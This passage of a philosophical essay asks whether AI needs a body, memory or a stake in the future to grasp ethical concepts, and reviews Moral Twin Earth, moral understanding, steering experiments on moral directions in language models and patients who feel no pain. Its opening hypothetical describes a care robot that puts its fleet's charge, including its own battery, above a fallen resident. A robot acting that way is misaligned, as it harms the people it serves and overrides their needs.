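If the causal theory is right, both may be speaking the truth, since her word tracks human needs and the robot's tracks the fleet's. In that case, the robot's body and history have given it a different concept without deepening its understanding of hers. If Horgan and Timmons are right that such speakers disagree, the robot is talking about the same thing she is, but it is mistaken about what is good despite its grounding. Neither result is what supporters of embodiment hoped for. The robot also acts on what it calls "good", which makes it more dangerous than a machine that only stores an odd definition.

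When a model first learns from text, what people wrote about human lives regulates its use of "good". On a causal theory, its word may therefore be more likely than the depot robot's to refer to human goodness. Post-training makes this less certain, because if graders reward whatever pleases them, their approval could be the property that regulates the model's use of "good".

### Realist replies

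Väyrynen defends Boyd by asking what would happen if the two communities kept thinking. They might converge, either on one community's view or on a third. In that case they were probably talking about the same property and had competing theories of it, so Boyd's account also implies that they disagree. Or they might never converge, even without bias and self-interest. Then, if realism is true, at most one community is getting closer to the truth about goodness, and something must explain why the other isn't. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in the other community's practices, or its initial beliefs were much further from the truth, or its methods of reasoning are less reliable. Väyrynen argues that in any of these cases it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same property, and the objection works only if this is obvious.

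For the robot, this makes a puzzle about meaning partly observable. Väyrynen points out that nobody on Earth has ever touched XYZ, whereas both moral communities are in contact with both of the disputed properties. The robot, too, now works among people whose needs it encounters all day. If it revises its use of "good" when residents object, and keeps the revisions, its use is converging with theirs. If it continues to put the fleet first, we would have to ask whether a preference for its own battery is a bias of the kind Boyd wanted to set aside or simply part of what its word means. A memory that preserved the residents' corrections could matter more here than a body with a battery that could run flat.

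*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers realists other replies. It argues that the thought experiment loses its force once someone fills in the details, and that taking its stipulations seriously gives us reason to revise our first reaction. It also proposes combining realism about moral judgments with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. Expressivists hold that such an "ought" expresses an attitude or a plan rather than describing anything. On this proposal, the robot and the resident may mean different things by "good" and still be in conflict, because one is for recharging now and the other is against it. That seems to fit their situation, since the question is whether anyone will lift her off the floor.

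Some philosophers accept that the two sides don't disagree, a reply that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines. Realism may still be true if they are right. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's point that a lack of disagreement doesn't show that either group fails to state truths independent of anyone's mind. Both could be stating such truths about different properties. This shouldn't reassure the resident, because the robot could have objectively true beliefs about what is good for the fleet and still leave her on the floor.

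In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) changes the theory. He suggests that the kinds that regulate our moral beliefs matter because of their normative significance, not because they explain events, and that we identify them through moral theory. A robot's charge level might then explain everything the robot says about "good" without being what the word refers to. The robot could still share our concept, but having a body would no longer be the reason it does.

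### One robot, two meanings

A long memory creates a separate difficulty for causal theories. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* starts from a case by Paul Boghossian in which someone moves Peter from Earth to Twin Earth without his noticing. According to the theories Boghossian criticises, Peter eventually has two concepts that he expresses with the word "water", one for H2O from his life on Earth and one for XYZ from Twin Earth. He looks at a lake, remembers another from his childhood, and concludes that there is water in both. He has equivocated between the two concepts, and he could not discover this however long he reflected.

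The paper then replaces "water" with "ought" in the case of Simon, who moves between communities where different properties regulate the word's use. The care robot could be in Simon's position. It remembers that it ought to have kept the fleet charged, judges that it ought now to sit with a frightened resident, and concludes that it has two duties of the same sort. If causal theories are true, the robot may be confusing two concepts. The paper treats this as a reason to reject such theories for normative concepts, since a rational agent should be able to avoid such a simple fallacy by thinking. Not everyone accepts that Peter would have both concepts at once. But anyone who keeps the causal theory has to accept that a memory can preserve a word perfectly while its reference changes.

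### Borrowing the word

An easier way for the robot to talk about human goodness is to use "good" to mean whatever the residents mean by it. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could tell. Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the belief is false, but it is still about arthritis because the patient uses the word as a member of a community that fixes its meaning.

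*Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a moral version, in which "right" refers to whatever people first used it for, as long as each speaker in an unbroken chain intended to refer to the same thing as the speaker before. Such a chain requires that intention, but not a body, a personal past or a stake in the future. Whether a language model has such intentions is controversial, but a body would not obviously supply them. The depot robots had bodies and still lacked the relevant intention.

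Ethical deference is less straightforward than deference about elms. Sayre-McCord notes that people don't think they should let scientists determine what "good" refers to, and Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that there are no accredited moral experts. Still, some people know better than others. Hills retells Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant examples. When women tell him that a man is sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. A care robot that can't see why a resident minds having her chin wiped in front of visitors is in a similar position. It can refer to humiliation by borrowing the word from her, and it should believe her, but it will need to ask again next time.

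### What the word does

Another group of theories holds that an ethical word gets its meaning from what people do with it. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that an act is right if it has the property that plays the role of rightness in folk morality, the theory implicit in everyday moral thought. That role would include platitudes linking rightness to fairness, promises and blame. If the role consists of links between beliefs, people have written most of it down, and a body adds at most some beliefs about bodies.

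Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) take this view furthest in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. They call values social objects, which a society builds up through many people's experience and records mainly in language. A child learns "fair" by linking it to effort, reward and what people deserve, and a model forms comparable links during training. They conclude that disembodiment is "almost required" for learning such concepts, because any one body gives a particular point of view that conflicts with what people share.

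The conclusion follows quickly from Pock and colleagues' definition of a concept as the set of its links to other experiences, including words. They add that it holds only if the training text represents society faithfully, and they acknowledge that the text leaves out cultures with strong oral traditions. If a resident grew up with strict but unwritten customs about who may wash whom, the robot's concept of modesty might not include those customs. Pock and colleagues' worry about particular points of view does apply to the depot robots, though, because those robots' bodies took them away from what people share.

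Many philosophers take Moral Twin Earth to show that the role must also be practical. On this view, a concept is the concept *wrong* partly because of how it connects with intentions and with emotions such as guilt. Some go further and hold that any two concepts with the same practical role must refer to the same property, which would mean that the depot robot and the resident disagree after all. If the role must be practical, a system that only produced verdicts would fall short, but the concepts of an agent acting through software could have much of the required role. The agent would need memory to have a concept like promising, because part of that concept's role is to make what the agent said on Monday a reason to act on Thursday. Suffering for a broken promise weeks later might strengthen this connection between words and action, but the connection doesn't consist in the suffering.

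### Does one have to feel it?

Sentimentalists make feeling part of moral judgment. As Alves explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for making moral judgments?* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that having emotions is necessary and sufficient for having ordinary moral concepts such as right and wrong. Prinz also understands emotions as perceptions of changes in one's body, such as a pounding heart. Together, these views imply that a machine with no bodily changes to perceive would have no moral concepts, which gives the strong claim its best support from any theory of meaning.

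They don't support every design, however. Prinz (2011) argues that the emotions behind moral judgment are anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, and that empathy is neither a component of moral judgment nor a necessary cause of it. So even if Asada's hypothesis about pain and empathy were correct, a robot that felt pain when a resident did would still lack the concept of wrongness until it could feel anger at whoever hurt her, or guilt if it had hurt her itself.

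The evidence for Prinz's view is disputed. Some of it comes from experiments in which hypnosis made people feel disgust. Jones (2006) objects that we can credit these people with moral concepts only if we suppose that they would withdraw a judgment on learning that the hypnosis fully explained it, because a genuine moral judgment has to respond to reasons. The same test would apply to a robot that blamed the nurse because its low battery made it feel bad. Jones thinks that neosentimentalism, on which judging an act wrong means judging that an emotion such as guilt or anger would be appropriate, could meet this requirement, as could theories that don't mention emotion. Under neosentimentalism, a robot would have to understand anger well enough to know when it was warranted, and it is easier to imagine a robot without a racing heart understanding anger than feeling it.

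The review *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* found that emotions often accompany moral judgments, but it found little evidence that emotions directly cause or constitute those judgments. People reliably felt emotions only when the conduct affected their own welfare or that of others they valued. This suggests that people can judge conduct without having a stake in it, although their feelings depend on having one.

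Rationalists hold that reasoning is enough to grasp ethical concepts. On their view, a robot has found a reason to keep its promises if it asks what would happen if everyone broke theirs when keeping them was inconvenient, and sees that promises would no longer be trusted. It doesn't need to feel anything, and it can think about distant consequences without being exposed to them. Memory still matters, because the robot can't respond to the reason "I promised her" if it doesn't know that it did.

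### Learning the point of a practice

Bernard Williams and John McDowell thought that people learn thick concepts by seeing what a community uses them for. Williams emphasised how local these concepts can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites "chaste", which belongs to a particular kind of sexual morality, and "noble", which serves a purpose in an honour culture. Different societies may even have different concepts of courage.

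Suppose the care staff in the home use "rushing" in their own way. A quick wash before an ambulance arrives isn't rushing, but a slow one is if the two aides talk only to each other throughout. New staff learn this as colleagues correct them, and they apply the word better once they see that it's about treating the resident as a job to finish. The robot could learn in the same way if it remembered the corrections. It might also help if the robot had been handled carelessly itself, or had stayed long enough to see a resident gradually stop talking to the people who wash her.

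None of this shows that the robot has to belong to the practice. McDowell's doubt was about outsiders who couldn't enter the outlook even in imagination, and Williams allowed that an observer could learn to follow such a word without sharing the values behind it. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that evaluative words seem to go beyond any neutral description for a general reason that isn't specific to evaluation. If so, "rushing" may be hard to point at for the same reason as "inflation". Williams's examples also raise the Twin Earth problem on a small scale. A robot that learned "difficult" on a ward where it means "asks for things" would grasp that practice and its point very well, and the resident would be worse off as a result.

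### Being told and understanding why

Having a concept doesn't guarantee that one understands much with it. Hills argues that moral understanding differs from the knowledge we get by trusting what someone tells us. Let *p* be the claim that it was wrong to announce the resident's need for a clean pad, and *q* the reason, that it exposed her dependence to the whole room. Let *p′* and *q′* be a similar claim and its reason, for instance about pinning her toilet schedule to her door. Someone who understands why *p* is true can:

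- follow another person's explanation of *p*;
- explain *p* in their own words;
- conclude *p* from *q*;
- conclude *p′* from *q′*;
- give *q* as the explanation when told *p*;
- give *q′* as the explanation when told *p′*.

A nurse can tell the robot that the announcement was wrong, and even why, without giving it these abilities. Hills compares them to know-how, which people acquire by practising. She also thinks these abilities matter for moral worth. If the robot keeps its promise only because a nurse said it should, it does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

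None of the six abilities on the list requires a body. An agent could practise them all in conversation, provided that the practice left a lasting change in it. Dishaw, in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, thinks that accounts like this leave out understanding how a consideration supports doing an action. The robot might explain perfectly why promises bind and still not see that this promise counts in favour of going to the garden when there is laundry to do.

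Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills ties moral understanding too closely to explanation. Sliwa holds that moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, a view more favourable to embodiment. Sliwa's imaginary Julie does the right thing because she notices what matters, but she shrugs when asked for her reasons. Experience can sharpen this kind of noticing. A woman who has worked somewhere hostile may recognise harassment sooner and give small slights their proper weight, without being any better at arguing about cases. Several models lacked something close to this skill when Kilov, Hendy and colleagues hid the important facts among irrelevant ones.

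Sliwa's most vivid example is George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. The condemned man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell saw for the first time what it means to kill a healthy, conscious person. But Orwell was a witness, in no danger himself, and Sliwa conveys his insight to readers by quoting him. Defenders of embodiment can reply that those readers understand the passage by drawing on their own bodily experience, such as stepping around puddles.

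Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that people who have suffered a serious wrong have to fit it into their own life story, and that living with that pain gives them a distinctive understanding of the wrong that a witness would lack. This is one reason why we wouldn't replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony with a historian's. Briana Toole and Lidal Dror, whom Vanello discusses, hold that people who have not suffered a form of oppression can in principle learn to recognise it and reason about it equally well. Vanello agrees that others can acquire many of the relevant abilities, but not this distinctive understanding. A robot could have it only if someone could wrong it and it carried the experience forward as part of its own past, but it needs far less than that to know that it shouldn't shout about the pad.

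In the table, "body" means a body that the agent must maintain. "Needed" means that a system without the ingredient would lack the concept or, in the last two rows, the understanding.

| Account | Body | Persistent memory | Long time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contact (Boyd) | Helpful, but may change the concept | Needed by the community, not by each member | Needed by the community, not by each member |
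| Deference (Putnam, Burge) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Role among beliefs (Jackson and Pettit) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Role in action as well | Helpful | Needed for promising | Helpful |
| Sentimentalism (Prinz) | Needed | Helpful, for guilt | Irrelevant |
| Rationalism | Irrelevant | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Shared practice (McDowell, Williams) | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
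| Understanding as explaining (Hills) | Irrelevant | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Understanding as knowing right from wrong (Sliwa) | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

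## How much of an ethical concept can be learned from text alone?

If an ethical concept consists largely of links to other concepts, a model trained on people's writing may have learned it. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some look inside a model for states that respond to care, fairness or betrayal, and their results suggest that models can learn ethical concepts well from text. Others ask a model about abstract words and compare its answers with people's. They have found a large difference that remains in bigger models.

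### Looking for "care" inside a model

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides morality into five recurring concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Rival psychologists think moral judgment reduces to perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for the five concerns in 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. The models came in seven pairs, each with one model that had only learned to predict text and one that had also gone through post-training.

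The materials were one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. That scene counts as a violation of care and resembles what a care robot would have to recognise in the dining room. Other scenes violate the other four foundations, and a control set shows people breaking only social conventions. Yu and colleagues started with published scenes and had a language model write more, until each category had over 200. Experts reviewed the new scenes, and 39 people who rated a mix of new and original scenes judged the new ones about as wrong as the originals.

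A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which turns the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers. Yu and colleagues recorded this list at the last token of every scene. To find a direction for care in a given layer, they took a difference of means:

v = (average list for care scenes) − (average list for comparison scenes)

They then scaled v to a length of 1. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for care scenes and (2, −2) for the comparison scenes. The difference, (3, 4), has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A text at (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, much nearer to the care average of 4.6 than to the comparison average of −0.4.

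Scenes written to a formula are easy to sort, so Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to compute the directions. In all seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions gave higher average scores to posts about the matching foundation. The gap was reliable but modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Given one matching post and one comparison post, the weakest directions would pick out the matching one a little over 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves, the best direction, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, would do so about 69% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

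Post-training changed directions that already existed in the models. It made care stand out 0.35 standard deviations more in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but made all five moral foundations stand out less in Qwen2.5-7B.

A researcher might be able to read off a direction that has no effect on what the model does. To check, Yu and colleagues added positive and negative multiples of each direction to one layer while the model answered a standard moral questionnaire. The additions were up to a fifth of the usual length of that layer's activation vector. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation increased almost linearly with the multiple added. The additions had little effect on general ability, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

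The effect also appeared on questions from outside the theory, though less reliably. Pushing a model from authority towards care should make it rate benevolence higher and tradition lower on a separate values questionnaire. The answers moved in the predicted direction in about 76% of cases. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted.

### A subject or a judgment?

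Yu and colleagues conclude that a structured morality can emerge from language alone, and that its several dimensions support pluralists over those who reduce morality to harm. The support for pluralism is weak because the method produces a direction for any label researchers supply. Five labels will yield five directions whether or not the model represents morality in five parts.

A more serious worry for the care robot is that a direction might track a text's topic instead of whether anyone in it did wrong. Yu and colleagues broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a layer's activity into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of the features closest to care look morally relevant, such as those for physical suffering and emotional distress. Others, such as early childhood development, look more like topics, as do government regulation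 and the founding of institutions among the features for authority. A robot that had only topic detectors would detect that the scene in the dining room involved an old woman and her care, but might miss that somebody had just humiliated her.

The experiment partly addresses this concern. The control scenes had the same form and everyday settings as the moral ones, so a direction could not simply pick up the style of scenes in which somebody misbehaves. Pushing a model towards care also changed how strongly it endorsed caring, not just the topic of its answers. But those answers were still ratings on a questionnaire, which did not require the model to notice a moral issue for itself.

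### Four things that come to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave models a task that psychologists had already given to people. The participant sees an abstract noun and writes the first four properties, situations or associations that come to mind. The example in the instructions is "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Each answer then goes into a category. A hug is sensorimotor, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is a verbal association, because it is linked to sympathy but doesn't describe it.

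In the original study, ten people responded to each word. Chlapanis and colleagues ran 21 models ten times each on 293 of the same words. The models gave sensorimotor and social answers about as often as people did, but they mentioned emotions and other internal states far less often and gave far more verbal associations.

| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Match with people when listing | Match with people when rating |
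|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) | 0.87 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The last two columns are correlations. Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether models mention emotions in response to the same words as people do, since a model could mention emotions as often as people but for the wrong words. They did the same for the other categories and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though they came from several companies.

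The ceiling of 0.97 estimates how well one panel of people would match another panel, and a single person would probably fall short of it. But when Chlapanis and colleagues pooled answers from all 21 models, the correlation was 0.39, little better than for one model. The models also saw English translations of the original German words, but translation can't explain the whole gap, because a second experiment with a different set of words gave nearly the same result. In that experiment, the task was to write five clues from which a partner could guess the word, and the best model reached 0.37 on abstract words against a ceiling of 0.92.

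The last column of the table comes from a different task, in which the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and social content. They did so by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.76 against a ceiling of 0.87. The gap between the tasks remains on 93 nouns that appear in both, where the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. A model may therefore agree that shame is emotional, yet give four answers about shame that mention no feelings.

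Despite this shortage, models can contain representations that correspond to feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues found features in two small Gemma models that tracked people's ratings, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8 for most dimensions. When they strengthened the feature for internal states in one of the models, the share of internal-state answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, recovers directions for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions show that text can teach a model to represent an emotion that nobody asked it to rate. Representing an emotion is still far from feeling it, since a novelist's notes on a character's shame also represent shame.

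### What size, training and pictures change

Larger models were not better at listing. Qwen3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 70B, and the largest Gemma model had the lowest score of the 21 models, 0.20.

Larger models did much better at rating the senses. The smallest Gemma model's ratings for colour, taste, touch, shape and sound had no useful relation to people's (−0.09), while the largest model's correlated at 0.70. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that language models recover the non-sensorimotor features of human concepts but not the sensorimotor ones. For the senses, that result now looks out of date, at least for ratings, since Gemini 3 Flash's correlated with people's at 0.89. The result still holds for movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how far words relate to moving oneself correlated at only 0.12, and larger models were not consistently better. Ratings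 of emotion and social content hardly depended on size, and even the small models did fairly well.

Models don't seem to leave out emotional properties just because they are asked for too few. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for eight or twelve properties instead of four, models still listed internal states at about half the human rate or less. They also asked three leading models to recall moments when they had personally encountered the thing, which made all three match people less well, perhaps because they had no such moments to recall. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.34 and left GPT-5.4's about the same.

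Post-training seems to cause part of the gap. Chlapanis and colleagues could compare only two small models with their versions from before post-training, but both earlier versions were closer to people. Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 before post-training and 0.36 after it, in the same format, and internal states fell from 22.5% of its answers to 17.6%. The comparison is imperfect because a model without post-training needs several worked examples before it will do the task, and those examples influence what it lists. Even so, some of the gap that appears to come from learning from text may come from training the model to be a helpful assistant. Verbal associations, however, were excessive both before and after post-training.

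Image input did not help Qwen3 models, contrary to what supporters of embodiment might expect. Chlapanis and colleagues could make only this one comparison, between text-only models and versions of the same size that also take images. At listing, the two versions were almost equal at the smaller size, and the version with images was worse by 0.10 at the larger size. At rating, the version with images was worse at both sizes. This doesn't prove that images do harm, because the versions may differ in other ways, such as the text they learned from.

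Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, reached a similar conclusion with older models. They asked four OpenAI models how strongly each of 3,611 words evokes six senses, including interoception, the perception of one's own bodily state. GPT-4o, which also handles audio and video, was no better grounded by their measures than GPT-4. But GPT-4 can also take images, so the comparison doesn't show how a text-only model would have done.

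Pictures might be the wrong remedy, because the models in *The Grounding Gap* already listed sensorimotor properties about as often as people did. They left out feelings, and a photograph of a woman in a dining room can show her face without showing that she is ashamed. If a body could supply what is missing, a camera and an arm would probably not be enough, because the body would also need internal states of its own to keep track of.

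### A shallower concept or a habit of speech?

Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take new ways of training or building models. That would follow if the lists measured how well a model grasps a concept, but they may measure something closer to style. Asked what comes to mind at the word "justice", a lawyer might say "court", "statute", "appeal" and "remedy", while a young child might say "angry" and "not fair". These answers wouldn't show that the child has the deeper concept. The lawyer has spent years giving a certain kind of answer, and a chatbot has likewise been trained to give a certain kind.

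The rankings also make it hard to read the lists as a measure of depth. If the lists measured depth, Qwen3 8B would understand abstract concepts better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and would have understood them better still before it was trained to answer questions. In the second experiment, no model scored above 0.53 on concrete nouns, against a ceiling of 0.92. Although the models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, as Chlapanis and colleagues emphasise, most of the gap between models and people was there for concrete nouns too. Much of it must therefore come from something other than a poor grasp of abstract ideas. It could be a general lack of experience, as supporters of embodiment would say, or a general habit of answering like a reference book.

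Yet what a model brings up unprompted can matter in practice. In the dining room, the robot has to take into account, without being asked, that a remark about a clean pad could embarrass her, while also dealing with the pad, the lunch trolley and the resident who needs help with a spoon. Models did well in the rating task, where the question named the dimension, but badly in the listing task, where it didn't. Several models had similar trouble with Kilov and colleagues' cluttered moral cases. If the two weaknesses have the same cause, the shortage of feeling in the lists is an early sign of a practical problem.

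Researchers could test this by checking whether models that list more internal states are also better at noticing a humiliation that isn't pointed out in a long, cluttered description of a morning's work. A stronger test would strengthen the internal-state feature in a single model, as Chlapanis and colleagues did, and see whether the model notices more. If it does, it already had the concept but wasn't using it when needed, and different training might fix this without giving the model a body. Otherwise, the lists mostly reflect the way the model has learned to talk. Neither experiment on property lists included such a test, and until someone runs one, 0.38 is weak evidence about moral understanding.

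### Can a text-trained model refer to humiliation at all?

A sceptic can accept every result so far and still object that directions and features are just numbers, which aren't about anything until a researcher interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. On their account, a model's states refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and training kept the states because they carry it. They have to show that a model trained on text can meet both conditions.

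A language model's states carry information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. People also rely on others to connect their words to the world. Most can refer to enriched uranium without having been near it, much as Putnam could refer to elms though he couldn't tell them from beeches. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in the chain that connects words to the things they refer to.

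Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments for the second condition. The first concerns post-training. If the people judging a model's answers prefer accurate ones, training strengthens the states that help the model get the facts right. It strengthens them because they track the facts, so they acquire the function of tracking them. Success then depends on how things are in the world, not just on which word comes next. They think the same may hold when judges reward answers for being helpful or harmless. If so, training that penalises belittling replies could give a model states whose function is to track belittlement.

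Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions inside the network that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. But Othello has fixed rules and only 64 squares, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to work only in some parts of ordinary text. Ethical concepts such as humiliation have no fixed rules, so for them the case rests mainly on the argument from post-training.

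Grindrod objects, as they report it, that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model's words mean anything, since models are already impressive without it. They answer that being impressive is separate from being about something, since a simple animal can have states that are about the world and a complicated machine can produce striking output without having any.

Their account does require a model to have a history of training, but not to have lived among people or to remember having done so. They imagine an untrained model whose weights happen to equal those of a trained one. It would produce the same sentences, but they hold that its states would refer to nothing, because no process had selected them for tracking anything.

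If either of their two arguments works, reference doesn't require a body. They also argue that a body isn't enough for reference, using the example of SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps that the robot carries out. The language model isn't trained further on the results, so the robot's success or failure doesn't change it, and its words refer to exactly what they did before it was connected to the robot. Training on images isn't always enough either. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, uses the features that distinguish one pair from another, but its training gave it no clear standard for representing the world correctly.

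Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a body can help. Newer robots such as RT-2 undergo further training on physical tasks, which selects for internal states that track whatever makes a grasp or a push succeed. This means that installing a chatbot in a nursing home's care robot would not by itself improve the chatbot's concept of humiliation. The model would also have to change in response to events such as a resident turning her face away.

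### The frog and the rater

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that this theory of reference was made for animals and stops working when philosophers apply it to text. In the theory's standard example, certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and frogs whose cells fired at the wrong things went hungry. The frog that represents the fly is also the one that eats or starves. With a language model, the model does the representing, but the raters are in contact with the world. They read an answer, compare it with what they know, and send back a score, so on Cojocariu's view the model is connected to the world only through them.

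Cojocariu also distinguishes between internal states that merely have causes in the world and those that are coupled to it. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is gone, but a model's states for "fire" would stay the same if every fire on Earth went out, because they depend on the text. Cojocariu imagines settlers who bring a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" to mean a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

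The Mars example is a weaker objection to learning from text than it looks. People have written a good deal about the Martian atmosphere, and a settler could tell the model that it was on Mars without retraining it. A person who had only read about Mars would also need to be told. The example does apply to changes that nobody writes down. If a resident who used to laugh about her forgetfulness begins to find the jokes painful, a model that learned about jokes from text will be out of date until it gets that information, and she may not want to say so.

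The uranium example shows that borrowed words can refer, which also weakens the charge of borrowing. Cojocariu replies that people who borrow a word already have experiences to coordinate it with, built up before they could speak. That may be true of everyone who has learned a language, but it wouldn't show that reference requires such experiences. The requirement is hard to check, because Cojocariu holds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words. A robot's conduct could count as evidence only if it showed something that command of words would not produce, and Cojocariu doesn't say what that would be.

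Some ethical words name things that can happen to a rater through reading, which the dispute's examples of frogs and flies do not capture. A rater who scores a sentence about uranium is reporting on something elsewhere, but one who reads a sneering reply and feels belittled has experienced what "belittle" describes. The training signal for wrongs committed in words can therefore come from the wrong itself, which almost closes the gap between text and world that worries Cojocariu. But raters see only a description of wrongs committed with a towel, a tone of voice or an open bathroom door, so the model learns about as much as the description includes.

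## What do people with unusual bodies, emotions or memories show?

A language model knows pain only from what people have written about it. A few people are in a partly similar position because they were born unable to feel pain and had to learn about it from others. Other people have lost social emotions or the memory of their own past. Psychologists and neurologists have tested many of these people on ethical questions, treating them as natural experiments because it would be wrong to cause such conditions deliberately.

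These cases mainly test the strong claim that nobody can properly grasp ethical concepts without a body and a history. If even one person clearly lacks something and still has an ethical concept, people can have that concept without it. Showing that something is necessary is much harder, because an illness rarely removes only one thing, and a difference between five patients and a few healthy people may be due to chance.

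The timing of the loss also matters. A carpenter who loses both hands at sixty still knows what a well-made joint is, but someone born without hands might have had trouble learning it. Similarly, a person who loses an emotion in middle age may keep ethical concepts that the emotion helped to form. Damage in adulthood therefore tests what people need to keep a concept. Only early damage tests what they need to acquire one, which an AI has to do without ever having had a body or a past.

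### Judging a pain one has never felt

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied people with congenital insensitivity to pain. According to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the twelve patients showed no discomfort at pinpricks, hard pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius on their limbs and faces.

The patients and a larger control group rated, from 1 to 10, how much various situations would hurt someone, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. They also judged pain from facial expressions and watched clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder falling on his back, without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction.

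The patients rated the described situations much as the controls did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. When they watched the clips, their ratings were lower and more variable than the controls' ratings, and they reacted with less distress. With only twelve patients, the study could have missed modest differences on the other tests. Even so, the patients had learned a good deal about what hurts without ever having felt pain.

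A silent fall is harder to judge than a face showing pain because the viewer has to imagine the pain. Similarly, in the nursing home, the pain of a resident who has learned to keep quiet when the care robot lifts her is harder to judge than that of one who cries out. But the patients misjudged how much pain people felt, which is a matter of fact, and they might have done better if somebody had told them how the people in the clips felt afterwards.

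Danziger and colleagues found that patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy saw more pain in both the faces and the clips, but they found no such link among the controls. Perhaps a person who has never felt pain must care enough to work out that someone else is in pain, which other people recognise without much effort.

Brain scans fit this explanation. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that Danziger's team scanned 13 patients and 13 controls as they watched injuries and pained faces. In both groups, this activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with pain. The patients had never felt physical pain, so this activity need not mean that observers simulate another person's pain with their own pain circuits, as many had thought. The same regions also respond to grief and social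 exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on emotional pain that they had felt. Empathy scores were linked to activity in regions that people use to take another's perspective, but only in the patients.

People without any rare condition also empathise with pain they have never felt. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who commented on the scans in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

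The patients had a lifetime to find another way of understanding pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that their brains developed differently as a result. In that experiment, participants whose own pain was dulled by hypnosis showed weaker brain responses to pain in others. A person who briefly loses a sensation may therefore lose something that a person born without it has learned to replace.

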